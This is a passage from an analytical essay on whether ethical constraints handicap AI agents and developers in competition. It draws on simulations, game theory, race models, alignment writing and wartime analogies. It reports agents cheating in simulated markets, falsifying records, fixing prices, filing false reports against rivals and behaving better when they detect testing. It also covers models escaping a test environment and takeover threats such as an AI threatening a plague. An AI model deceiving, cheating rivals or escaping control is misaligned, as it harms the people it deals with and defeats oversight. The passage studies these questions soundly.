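| Performance targets, Li and colleagues | Weak automated checks, then judges after the run | Nothing during the task | No | It could meet the target |
| Programming teams, Vaid | Teammates, and a reviewer in one experiment | Rejection, or a penalty after an audit | In some experiments | The automated check accepted it |

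Misconduct was least effective where the simulation penalized it automatically, and more effective where victims couldn't check a claim or respond to it. The meme market supports this most directly, because only the removal rate changes there. Harmful memes are the better choice in 28 events at a 10% removal rate and in none at 30%.

Repeated play alone did not protect honest agents. Claude could not punish o3 after o3 eliminated it. In the July Arena contest, according to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not judge a rival by its conduct in earlier contests. Repetition should help more when victims notice the offence, survive it and can choose other partners.

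Agents can also abuse enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated contests between marketers and between chatbot services, and let the competing agents report one another for breaking rules. At first, any report removed the accused. Badly behaved agents filed false reports against honest competitors, and the honest agents disappeared almost as fast as the dishonest ones.

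In a third simulation, where agents fished from a shared lake, the same badly behaved models made mostly accurate reports, because overfishing by others hurt them too. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports. A constrained agent may therefore do worse under a crude punishment system than its designers expect, even if the rules favor it.

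### How far to trust the simulations

These experiments are better evidence about how agents behave under pressure than about which agents would win in the real world. Researchers can directly observe an agent falsifying a patient's record, but whether this benefits the agent depends on a removal rate, a simulated customer or a scoring rule that the researchers designed.

The agents may also recognise a simulation and behave better than usual, as peralice's test of Fable 5.2 suggested. But they could equally behave worse, for example by fixing prices in a simulated vending business because they see no real customers to harm. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

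Most of the contests also compare models that differ in much more than their constraints. When GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7, the reason could be better planning, better arithmetic or better conduct. El and Zou avoided this problem by setting each model against its own earlier version, but their training changed the model's persuasiveness as well as its honesty. A cleaner test would run two copies of one model, only one of them forbidden to lie, against the same rivals many times. Varying the chance that a lie is detected would show how likely detection must be before the honest copy wins.

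## What changes when others can see the constraint

In most of the simulated contests, agents could not tell which rules their rivals followed. But people react to limits they know about. Enemy soldiers may surrender more readily if they expect to be spared, and gunmen may fight from houses they expect aircraft to avoid. Such reactions count for little in the best-known argument that competition will favour unscrupulous AI.

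### Hendrycks's selection argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He reasons that natural selection may become the main force shaping AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

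The first premise relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies adapt models to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy the models that sell. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have mostly produced tame animals. People can similarly select AI systems for safety.

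Hendrycks replies that competition will stop them, because companies and countries that insist on careful oversight will lose to those that don't. As evidence, he cites the move from programs whose rules engineers could inspect, such as Deep Blue, the 1997 chess champion, to neural networks that even their creators don't fully understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they gave up scruples, and on Gray Swan's tracker, models from two leading developers have the lowest cheating rates.

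To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. He writes that agents with the weaker rule will generally do better "because they have more options". They may rarely break the law, but they can do so whenever it is profitable and nobody is looking. This applies the subset argument to a whole population, and it has the same weakness of assuming that other people treat the two companies alike. A supplier who knew about the second company's instructions might demand payment in advance.

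Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might cooperate with one another in return for favours or a good reputation, but doubts that they would cooperate with humans once humans had little to offer them. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. This is a good reply to anyone who expects powerful AI to become kind by itself, but it is less relevant to a company choosing an agent to deal with other companies, which still have plenty to offer. Hendrycks also doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and suggests that better training objectives, internal constraints and regulation could counteract selection.

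### Binding oneself on purpose

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how having fewer options can be an advantage. He describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it, and it can backfire if the seller has already bound himself to a higher price. The buyer can get the same effect by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time.

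The buyer binds himself to get a larger share of the gains. An ethical constraint is usually closer to a promise, which can create gains for both sides. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) applies this reasoning to conscience. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but if other people know about the blushing, that person has a great advantage in situations that require trust. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* gives one of Frank's examples, in which two friends consider opening a restaurant where one would cook and the other would keep the books. Each could easily cheat the other, but a visible conscience could make the partnership possible.

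Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, use a simple trust game to show how a visible constraint can benefit the person who has it. One player has €3 and can keep it or send it to another player. If she sends it, the money doubles to €6, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a sender who foresees this keeps her €3 and the receiver gets nothing. If the sender knows that the receiver's conscience will make him return €4, she sends the money and ends up with €4, while he keeps €2. Returning the €4 costs the receiver money, but he is still €2 better off than a selfish receiver whom the sender would not trust. He may also gain because senders who can choose their partners will choose him.

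People who fake commitment could win trust and then keep the money. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that this objection is valid but set it aside, pointing to experiments in which people do return money. They also note that commitment can support vengefulness as well as honesty.

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, offer a related explanation of why people trust those who cooperate without checking what they could gain by defecting. Not checking shows that a large temptation won't sway them. An AI that breaks the law whenever the profits exceed the fines has to check every time, so others can expect it to give in when the profit is large enough.

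### Programs that read each other

Software may make faking harder, because one program can inspect another's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs used below, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
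|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. The simplest solution, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces back to papers from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so both defect and that player gets 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

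This solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that just adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Researchers have since designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, so the two no longer need identical code. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The cooperation can also harm others, since competing sellers could use the same method to enforce a price cartel.

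### An AI that can only cooperate

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to respond to Hendrycks. In its model, each person plays once with a random stranger. Selfish people care only about the game's payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus of 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 they could get by cheating. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

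Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 6q to her, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so she needs q to be at least one half. Ao and Wu write T for the payoff from cheating a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), S for being cheated (0) and b for the bonus (3). The threshold is then

(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2.

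Selfish people always defect, so without AI, cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half the population. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, even when two people meet who would both rather cooperate.

Each person now chooses an AI agent to play for them. One kind, which Ao and Wu call moral AI, can only cooperate, while the other can choose either option. Before play begins, each person sees which kind the other has chosen.

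Suppose nobody uses the constrained AI yet, and conditional cooperators are a share x of the population, below one half. One of them considers adopting it. If she meets another conditional cooperator, he sees that her AI must cooperate and cooperates too, so she gets 6 instead of 1. If she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting is worthwhile when 5x > 1 − x, which means that x must be above

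(P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1 / (3 + 3 − 0) = 1/6.

When conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and a half of the population, the constrained AI allows cooperation that would otherwise be impossible. Removing an option from the AI helps its user because it changes what other people do.

But it changes only what conditional cooperators do. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), a critique of Frank, argues that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in Prisoner's Dilemmas. Ao and Wu's model fits this distinction because the bonus turns the game into an assurance game for conditional cooperators, while selfish people still face a Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against the constrained AI.

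### How the constrained AI loses its users

If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the model predicts that 70% of them will adopt the constrained AI, or 28% of the whole population. The others keep their options open, cooperate with constrained users and defect against everyone else. Leaving out the bonus, the average payoffs are:

| Type of person | AI | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
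| Conditional cooperator | Constrained | 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 0 | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 | 1.56 |
| Selfish | Unconstrained | 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than the payoff of 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it falls from 40% to 30% and then 20%, the share of the population using the constrained AI falls from 28% to 16% and then 4%. Use approaches zero as the share of conditional cooperators approaches a sixth. The constrained AI brings cooperation for a while, but it also reduces the share of conditional cooperators, which would have stayed at 40% without AI because everyone would have earned the same.

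Ao and Wu point out that this resembles Hendrycks's conclusion but follows almost the opposite logic. People want the constrained AI because of its constraint, but demand falls because selfish people exploit those who use it. In the model, people's preferences evolve, not the AI systems. Those preferences might change much more slowly than AI products do, and then the erosion would hardly matter for today's developers. The erosion could be faster among companies if exploited ones go bankrupt. Ao and Wu have no data on the speed of either process.

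### Hidden and leaky constraints

Ao and Wu also consider the case where people can see which AI the other side is using only with probability ρ. The threshold for adoption then rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ), provided ρ is above a third. At ρ = 1/2 the threshold is one third, so people give up the constrained AI sooner, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at a third instead of a sixth. In this model, better disclosure makes cooperation possible in more populations but also lets the share of conditional cooperators fall further.

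A slightly leaky constraint has the opposite effect on the threshold. Suppose the constraint fails 10% of the time, leaving the user free to defect, and everyone knows this. The threshold falls to

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 15.5%,

compared with 16.7% for a perfect constraint. The user can sometimes protect herself or take advantage of her partner, and still keeps the trust of conditional cooperators.

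*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) seems to contradict this, since it warns that visible loopholes weaken a commitment. The leak does weaken it, but conditional cooperators need only a 50% chance of cooperation and still have at least 90%. Ao and Wu's result applies only to small leaks, below a third with these payoffs. It also requires people to know how often the constraint fails, and after a well-publicised failure they might overestimate how often it does.

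### Refusing to deal

The most important extension lets people refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. If either refuses, both get a payoff o, which is more than 0 but less than 3. One equilibrium is then for everyone to use the constrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't, which gives everyone 3. A selfish person who switches to the unconstrained AI finds no partner and gets only o, so he has no reason to switch. Selfish people and conditional cooperators therefore get the same payoff, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling.

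Other equilibria are worse for conditional cooperators. Suppose they make up 10% of the population and walking away is worth 0.5. They may all use the constrained AI and deal only with each other, while selfish people do the same with the unconstrained AI. Conditional cooperators then average

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and selfish people average

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

Refusing is a large disadvantage when most strangers are selfish. Without the right to refuse, nobody would adopt the constrained AI at 10%, and the erosion would already have stopped. The right to refuse can therefore make the erosion go further.

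Even a good alternative doesn't always solve the problem. If walking away is worth 2, some conditional cooperators still keep the unconstrained AI in some equilibria, so a constrained user who meets an unconstrained AI can't tell whether its owner is selfish. She values mutual cooperation at 6, so a one-in-three chance of it is worth as much to her as walking away. Some constrained users take that risk, which lets selfish people profit.

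Conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any of the model's equilibria, so refusing to deal with selfish people can remove their disadvantage but can't put them ahead. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a population will reach, but a marketplace could settle this by admitting only constrained agents. Buyers can also refuse to deal with constrained sellers, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its limits on military use.

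### Repeated dealings and conditional rules

Ao and Wu assume that strangers meet once, at random, which favours exploitation because a cheat never meets his victim again and has no reputation to lose. Businesses usually deal with each other many times, and can often split a large deal into small ones. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in a hundred instalments of $10,000, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than $10,000 at a time. An AI agent could do the same with a new supplier, as long as the supplier can't easily return under another name.

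The order of moves matters too. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that games in which people act in turn explain human morality better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. In their trust game, even a selfish sender gains by trusting a committed receiver, because she gets €4 instead of €3 and has no later chance to cheat him. This is similar to a customer paying an online seller in advance. An AI that visibly couldn't cheat customers might attract selfish customers as well as honest ones, giving its owner an advantage that isn't captured in Ao and Wu's game, where players move simultaneously.

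Their constrained AI is also unusually easy to exploit, because it cooperates even with an agent that is free to cheat it. Suppose instead that people could choose an AI that cooperates only with AIs of its own kind, as in Tennenholtz's game. If a share k of the population uses it and everyone else defects, each user averages 3k + (1 − k), while everyone else gets 1. At k = 20%, users average 1.4. Selfish people would want this AI too, since it brings a higher payoff and they couldn't exploit its users by defecting. A rule against lying allows this kind of caution, since an honest agent can still demand a deposit or stop trading with a liar.

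Some ethical rules can't be conditional in this way. An army must spare prisoners even if its enemy kills them, and an AI that refuses to help build biological weapons shouldn't make an exception for unscrupulous customers. But these rules protect people outside the deal. A customer gains nothing directly from an AI's refusal to help others build weapons, so he has little reason to reward it, and a less scrupulous developer may take the business the AI turns down. Ao and Wu's argument for visible constraints is therefore strongest for rules that protect the people whose cooperation the agent needs.

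Those people must also be able to check the rule. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that requires each AI agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. A developer can publish its rules, but models such as Claude Opus 4.7 behave well in some settings and badly in others. A supplier might therefore learn little from even an accurate card about whether to trust an agent.

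## When a cost becomes decisive, and which findings from war apply to AI

A safety constraint that outsiders can't check earns its developer little trust, but the competitive disadvantage it creates may still be too small to matter. Whether that disadvantage decides a race depends on how it grows over time and how far ahead the developer starts. People's reactions can also change the disadvantage, as they did in some of the wars, so it matters which of those reactions would occur with AI.

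### A week's delay or a growing gap

Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every three months, so that after t months it is 2^(t/3) times what it was. A safety measure that makes every model 5% less capable, without slowing improvement, delays the developer by d months, where

2^(−d/3) = 0.95.

This gives d ≈ 0.22, or about a week. The delay stays the same however long the race lasts.

A measure that slows improvement by 5% does more damage because the gap grows each year. If a rival doubles its capability four times in a year, the careful developer doubles its own 3.8 times, so the rival ends the year 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as capable. After ten years, the rival has doubled its capability 40 times and the careful developer 38 times, so the rival is four times as capable.

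| Effect of the safety measure | Rival's advantage after one year | Rival's advantage after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is 5% less capable | 5% (about a week) | 5% (about a week) |
| Improvement is 5% slower | 15% (about 18 days) | 300% (six months) |

Tests before and after safety training measure one-off losses. Monitoring could cause either a one-off loss or slower growth, depending on which chips it uses. Taking chips from serving customers mainly loses the company sales, while taking them from experiments delays the next model and the one after that. As AI systems do more of the research, even a one-off loss of ability could slow growth, because a weaker model would contribute less to that research.

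The calculation simplifies capability to a single number that grows steadily. A model that scores 5% lower on a mathematics test may not be 5% less useful for other tasks.

### Head starts and finish lines

A developer that starts ahead can progress more slowly than its rival and still stay ahead for a while. If it leads by L months and its progress is slower by a share s, the rival catches up after L/s months. With a four-month lead, that takes 80 months if progress is 5% slower and 20 months if it is 20% slower.

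Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, which may explain the difference. The analysis also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025.

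These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they don't show how careless developers compare with careful ones. Leading companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out a week apart in April 2026 and scored 156 and 158, with margins of error that overlap almost completely.

Some people expect the race to have a finish line, a level of capability after which nobody can catch the leader. If a rival would need T months to get there, the careful developer still arrives first as long as

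s < L/T.

A developer with a four-month lead and 18 months of work left can take up to 22% longer without being overtaken. With eight months left, it can take up to 50% longer. A pause uses up the lead day for day, so it must be shorter than four months no matter how much work is left. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, a fifth of a four-month lead.

When two developers are evenly matched and their finishing dates are certain, any delay decides the race. Real projects are less predictable. Suppose each developer's finishing date varies independently, with a standard deviation of four months. A developer that loses a week then finishes first 48% of the time instead of 50%. One that is 5% slower over 18 months loses about four weeks, and its chance of finishing first falls to 43%.

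### Growth that feeds on itself

A one-off loss can also grow if bigger competitors grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this for whole economies. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. The essay models this as

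Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k sets the pace. The growth rate rises with output, so a small lead widens. If one country starts 5% larger than another, it is about 10% larger by the time the smaller one has doubled, and about 91% larger by the time the smaller one has grown tenfold. Under ordinary exponential growth it would have stayed 5% larger.

The essay then argues that other countries could stop the leader by trading with one another. They would grow as a bloc, so a leader with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the other three quarters. It would need more than half. The essay suggests the United States could reach that share through AI, citing the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the industrial revolution. The leader would also need imports, since no country makes everything it needs, but it might accept a temporary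 fall in output for lasting dominance.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader worked hard to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably still outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying.

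Copying lets a careful developer that has fallen behind catch up, but it also lets careless rivals use what a careful leader discovers. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety work therefore has to protect its methods from theft.

### Copying a ruthless rival

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) asked whether good values are a handicap. In his example, unaligned AI, which doesn't pursue what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, humans should end up with 99% of the influence.

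This requires that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group of similar size has a strategy that gains about as much influence, which the group can later use however it likes. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI whose goal is to cure diseases can earn money in the same way, and differ only in how they spend it.

A limit on methods is harder to reconcile with the assumption than a difference in final goals, because an AI that may not commit fraud can't copy a rival's fraud. But it only needs a strategy that works about as well, and a large majority can keep most of its influence even if it is much less effective. If each of the 99 groups were only half as effective, together they would still end up with about 98% of the influence. If their influence doubled every three months but grew 5% more slowly than the rival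 AI's, the rival would take about 33 years to catch up.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment itself, because people who can't make a capable AI pursue their goals can't use it to compete. Several others involve methods that decent people can't or won't copy:

- An AI could threaten to release a plague. Humans can't make the same threat back, because the AI doesn't get ill.
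- A group with 1% of the power could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority has too much to lose to do the same.
- Someone who doesn't mind a risk of extinction can use dangerous technologies that cautious people avoid.
- Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values, which would give their supporters an advantage in persuasion.

A successful surprise attack would also end the contest before anyone could respond. The assumption requires only that the majority have an equally good strategy available, but a majority that doesn't know it has an enemy is unlikely to use it.

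Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected in the comments that safety itself makes an AI less competitive. Dai argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, respects its user's short-term preferences even when they are mistaken. A rival AI with no such user avoids those mistakes and may use strategies too complex for a person to understand. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant instructions such as making money while keeping the user in control of the company, rather than detailed orders such as starting a car company.

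This answer removes much of the competitive disadvantage, because the AI can choose its own methods. The difficulty then is whether the user remains in control. Users who approve only the general aim have to trust the AI with the rest, but approving every step slows it down.

### Values that lose even when alignment works

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the resources needed to get an AI to pursue good values from the competitive disadvantage of the values themselves. Even if alignment required no extra resources, an AI that refused to lie or steal could lose to one that did both.

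He also separates this from wasteful competition such as an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to stop. An agreement can help them do so, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier. His hardest case is an agent that values growth for its own sake, which he compares to a locust. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason not to waste a galaxy's resources, but a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. It would also refuse any agreement to slow down, because it wants to consume rapidly.

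Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to prevent or limit this kind of competition. But he worries that a power strong enough to stop such agents from arising could become tyrannical or stop all change.

How much the locusts gain depends on whether they can take what others already hold. If two civilisations expand towards each other and the locusts travel 1% faster, the locusts claim about 50.2% of the distance between the two. The slower side loses very little if each side can defend what it has reached, but the locusts may eventually take everything if attackers usually win.

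A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, because an attacker has to send expensive forces a very long way. By that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Others pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that a race to launch probes would favour whoever spent the least time thinking. Nobody has good evidence for any of these estimates.

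An audience member objected that some bad values would be handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that choosing the most dangerous competitor from every possible set of values was "a little cheat-sy". A real contest might never produce such a competitor, so his argument is better evidence that good values could lose than that they will. But the worry that rules against lying and stealing are a handicap doesn't depend on so extreme a competitor, since ordinary competitors already break those rules.

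### Competition that produces cooperation

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that competition can also create the values people fear it will destroy. Humans evolved under harsh competition, yet became capable of friendship and fairness. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, so competition rewards cooperation and ways of punishing cheats. Competition also does not always end with one competitor taking over. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, much as weaker states form a coalition against a strong one.

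Millidge doesn't think this happens everywhere. He names six conditions:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by working together.
- Cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it.
- They remember past conduct and meet again.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best moment to cheat in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

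AI systems could meet some of these conditions better than people. They could remember every past dealing and share information far faster than speech allows. They might also read one another's internal states, which would make cheating difficult. Cooperation could then become so secure that values against cheating would no longer be needed.

Other conditions are less likely to hold. One system may become far more powerful than the rest. A very capable system might also calculate when theft would be worthwhile instead of following a rule against it. Millidge thinks such systems could still cooperate, but without anything a moral philosopher would call values.

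The main objection in the replies to Millidge is that AI systems might cooperate only with each other. Human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and humans have treated weaker animals much worse. Another objection is that cooperating with a friend because it is useful differs from valuing the friend for their own sake. Someone who cooperates only for gain will turn on an ally when the gain disappears, even if cooperation had become a habit. Both objections seem right. Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect order among competing AI systems, but much less reason to expect that order to include people.

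### What each wartime mechanism needs

Restraint in war also helps only under certain conditions. The table lists the conditions for each mechanism and whether AI developers, the agents they deploy, or AI systems competing for power for themselves are likely to meet them.

| Mechanism | What it needs | AI developers | Deployed agents | Rival AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People who know something useful and can withhold it | Yes | Yes, if customers choose what to share | Only while they need people |
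| Revenge | Victims who know who harmed them and can hit back | Yes, through courts, voters and customers | Mostly through their owners | Only if the victims keep some power |
| Deterrence | A threat that people can escape by obeying | Rarely, where the law restrains them | Only if their owners misuse them | Possibly better than armies |
| Deprivation | A supply that the other side can't replace | Yes, especially advanced chips | Rarely | Yes |
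| Surrender | A believable promise of good treatment | In mergers and agreements | Rarely | If they can check promises |
| Exploitation of rules | An opponent who learns the rule and can use it | Yes | Yes, very easily | Yes |

### Information and revenge

AI developers depend on outsiders for information, somewhat as armies in Iraq depended on local residents. Users notice faults that tests missed and outside researchers report weaknesses, so a company that treats them badly may hear about fewer problems. An angry customer can also switch companies with much less risk than an Iraqi informer took. But the measured loss of tips in Iraq was small even though the harm was a civilian's death, so a developer that does milder harm may lose very little information.

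This dependence could end. Forethought expects that American AI companies would at first still need foreign workers, factories and raw materials. An AI might design a robot that German workers would build in a German factory. While that lasts, people can refuse to help. A system that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would no longer need their help, and angering people would matter only if they could still attack it.

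Retaliation may also come too late. In Afghanistan, the rise in attacks peaked 14 weeks after soldiers harmed civilians. If AI capability doubles every three months, it more than doubles in that time. The delayed attacks that Souleimanov and Siroky describe in Chechnya came after at least six or nine months, long enough for capability to grow four- to eightfold at that rate. Courts and legislatures often take even longer to respond.

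People must also notice the harm. Afghan villagers could often tell whose soldiers had shot their neighbours. If an AI agent misleads a customer about a price, the customer may never find out, in which case honesty gives the agent no advantage. Outsiders could learn more from a model's logs and from tests of its internal activity than villagers ever learned about an army, but only if the developer keeps the logs and gives outsiders access.

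### Deterrence and deprivation

The failure of bombing in Vietnam is weak evidence that AI-assisted repression would fail. American planners often didn't know who was helping the Viet Cong, but a government that uses AI to read messages and track movements might know who its opponents are. It could threaten individuals for what they had done, so people could more easily avoid punishment by obeying and would have less reason to think it was random. A government that followed an ethical rule against such surveillance could therefore give up a real advantage.

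Deprivation applies well to AI because, as in Malaya, it can work even on people who resent the side using it. AI developers depend on advanced chips, and Forethought suggests that the United States and its allies could outgrow authoritarian rivals by extending their existing export controls. Cutting off chips need not starve anyone, so a careful side can use this method without abandoning its rules. It works less well once a rival has the chips or has copied a finished model.

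Deprivation also works against people, who need food, clean water and a tolerable climate. An AI needs electricity and hardware instead, so a hostile system with its own secure supplies could damage what people need without suffering equally. Christiano's plague example has the same imbalance. The evidence from war is not very reassuring here, because harsh methods worked best for armies that didn't need the population's support.

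### Surrender and the exploitation of rules

A losing AI developer faces a milder version of the surrounded soldier's choice between surrendering and fighting on. It might stop racing if the leader offered it a share of the benefits and a say in how the technology is used. The offer would be more believable if the leader had a record of honesty. But if the leader is about to become impossible to catch, its rivals must trust a promise that nobody will be able to enforce later. A prisoner has more protection, because his army or government might retaliate if his captors mistreat him.

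AI systems might settle such contests by merging. Millidge argues that a system that cares only about paperclips will struggle to persuade others to join it, whereas one with more widely shared values could grow by agreement. A commenter suggested in reply that a system with 1% of the bargaining power could join in return for a 1% weight in the combined goals. Both sides might prefer this to a fight, but each would have to check that the merged system kept the agreed weights, and people left out of the deal would gain nothing from it.

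Adversaries who exploit rules are probably a bigger problem for AI than they were for armies. A Taliban fighter who tested whether ISAF would strike a house risked his life each time. A user can test an AI's refusals thousands of times for a few dollars, and whatever works on one copy usually works on the rest. But a developer can update every copy at once, while a general has to retrain thousands of soldiers.

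### Accidents and slow feedback

Shelling a village hurt an army mainly through how villagers and rebels responded, but an unsafe AI can harm its builder even if nobody else reacts. For example, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, the company had to stop some of its training.

A developer that ignores safety may therefore not be faster. In the earlier example, 5% slower progress costs about 18 days in a year. Suppose that skipping the safety measure avoids this delay but adds a 10% chance of an accident that stops work for six months. The expected delay from the accident is

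0.10 × 6 = 0.6 months,

which is also about 18 days. Above 10%, skipping the measure makes the developer slower on average. If the accident could also put the AI beyond anyone's control, even a much smaller chance might outweigh the time saved, because a developer gains nothing by winning a race and then losing control of the winner.

The developer may still take the risk because it keeps most of the profit from finishing early, while the harm from an accident could fall largely on other people. An army that shelled villages also pushed the harm onto others, but its soldiers often had to keep living among the survivors.

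The war studies are also limited to human organisations. Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much from a hundred years of success for liberal societies about all the political arrangements that might compete with them, and the same caution applies to two centuries of evidence from human armies. Human organisations also learn slowly, whereas an AI developer can compare two versions of an agent on thousands of customers within days. Faster feedback should reduce the misjudgements that made some rules useful in war, at least for common harms that show up in the data. It helps much less with rare disasters, because a developer may see no warning in its results before the first one.
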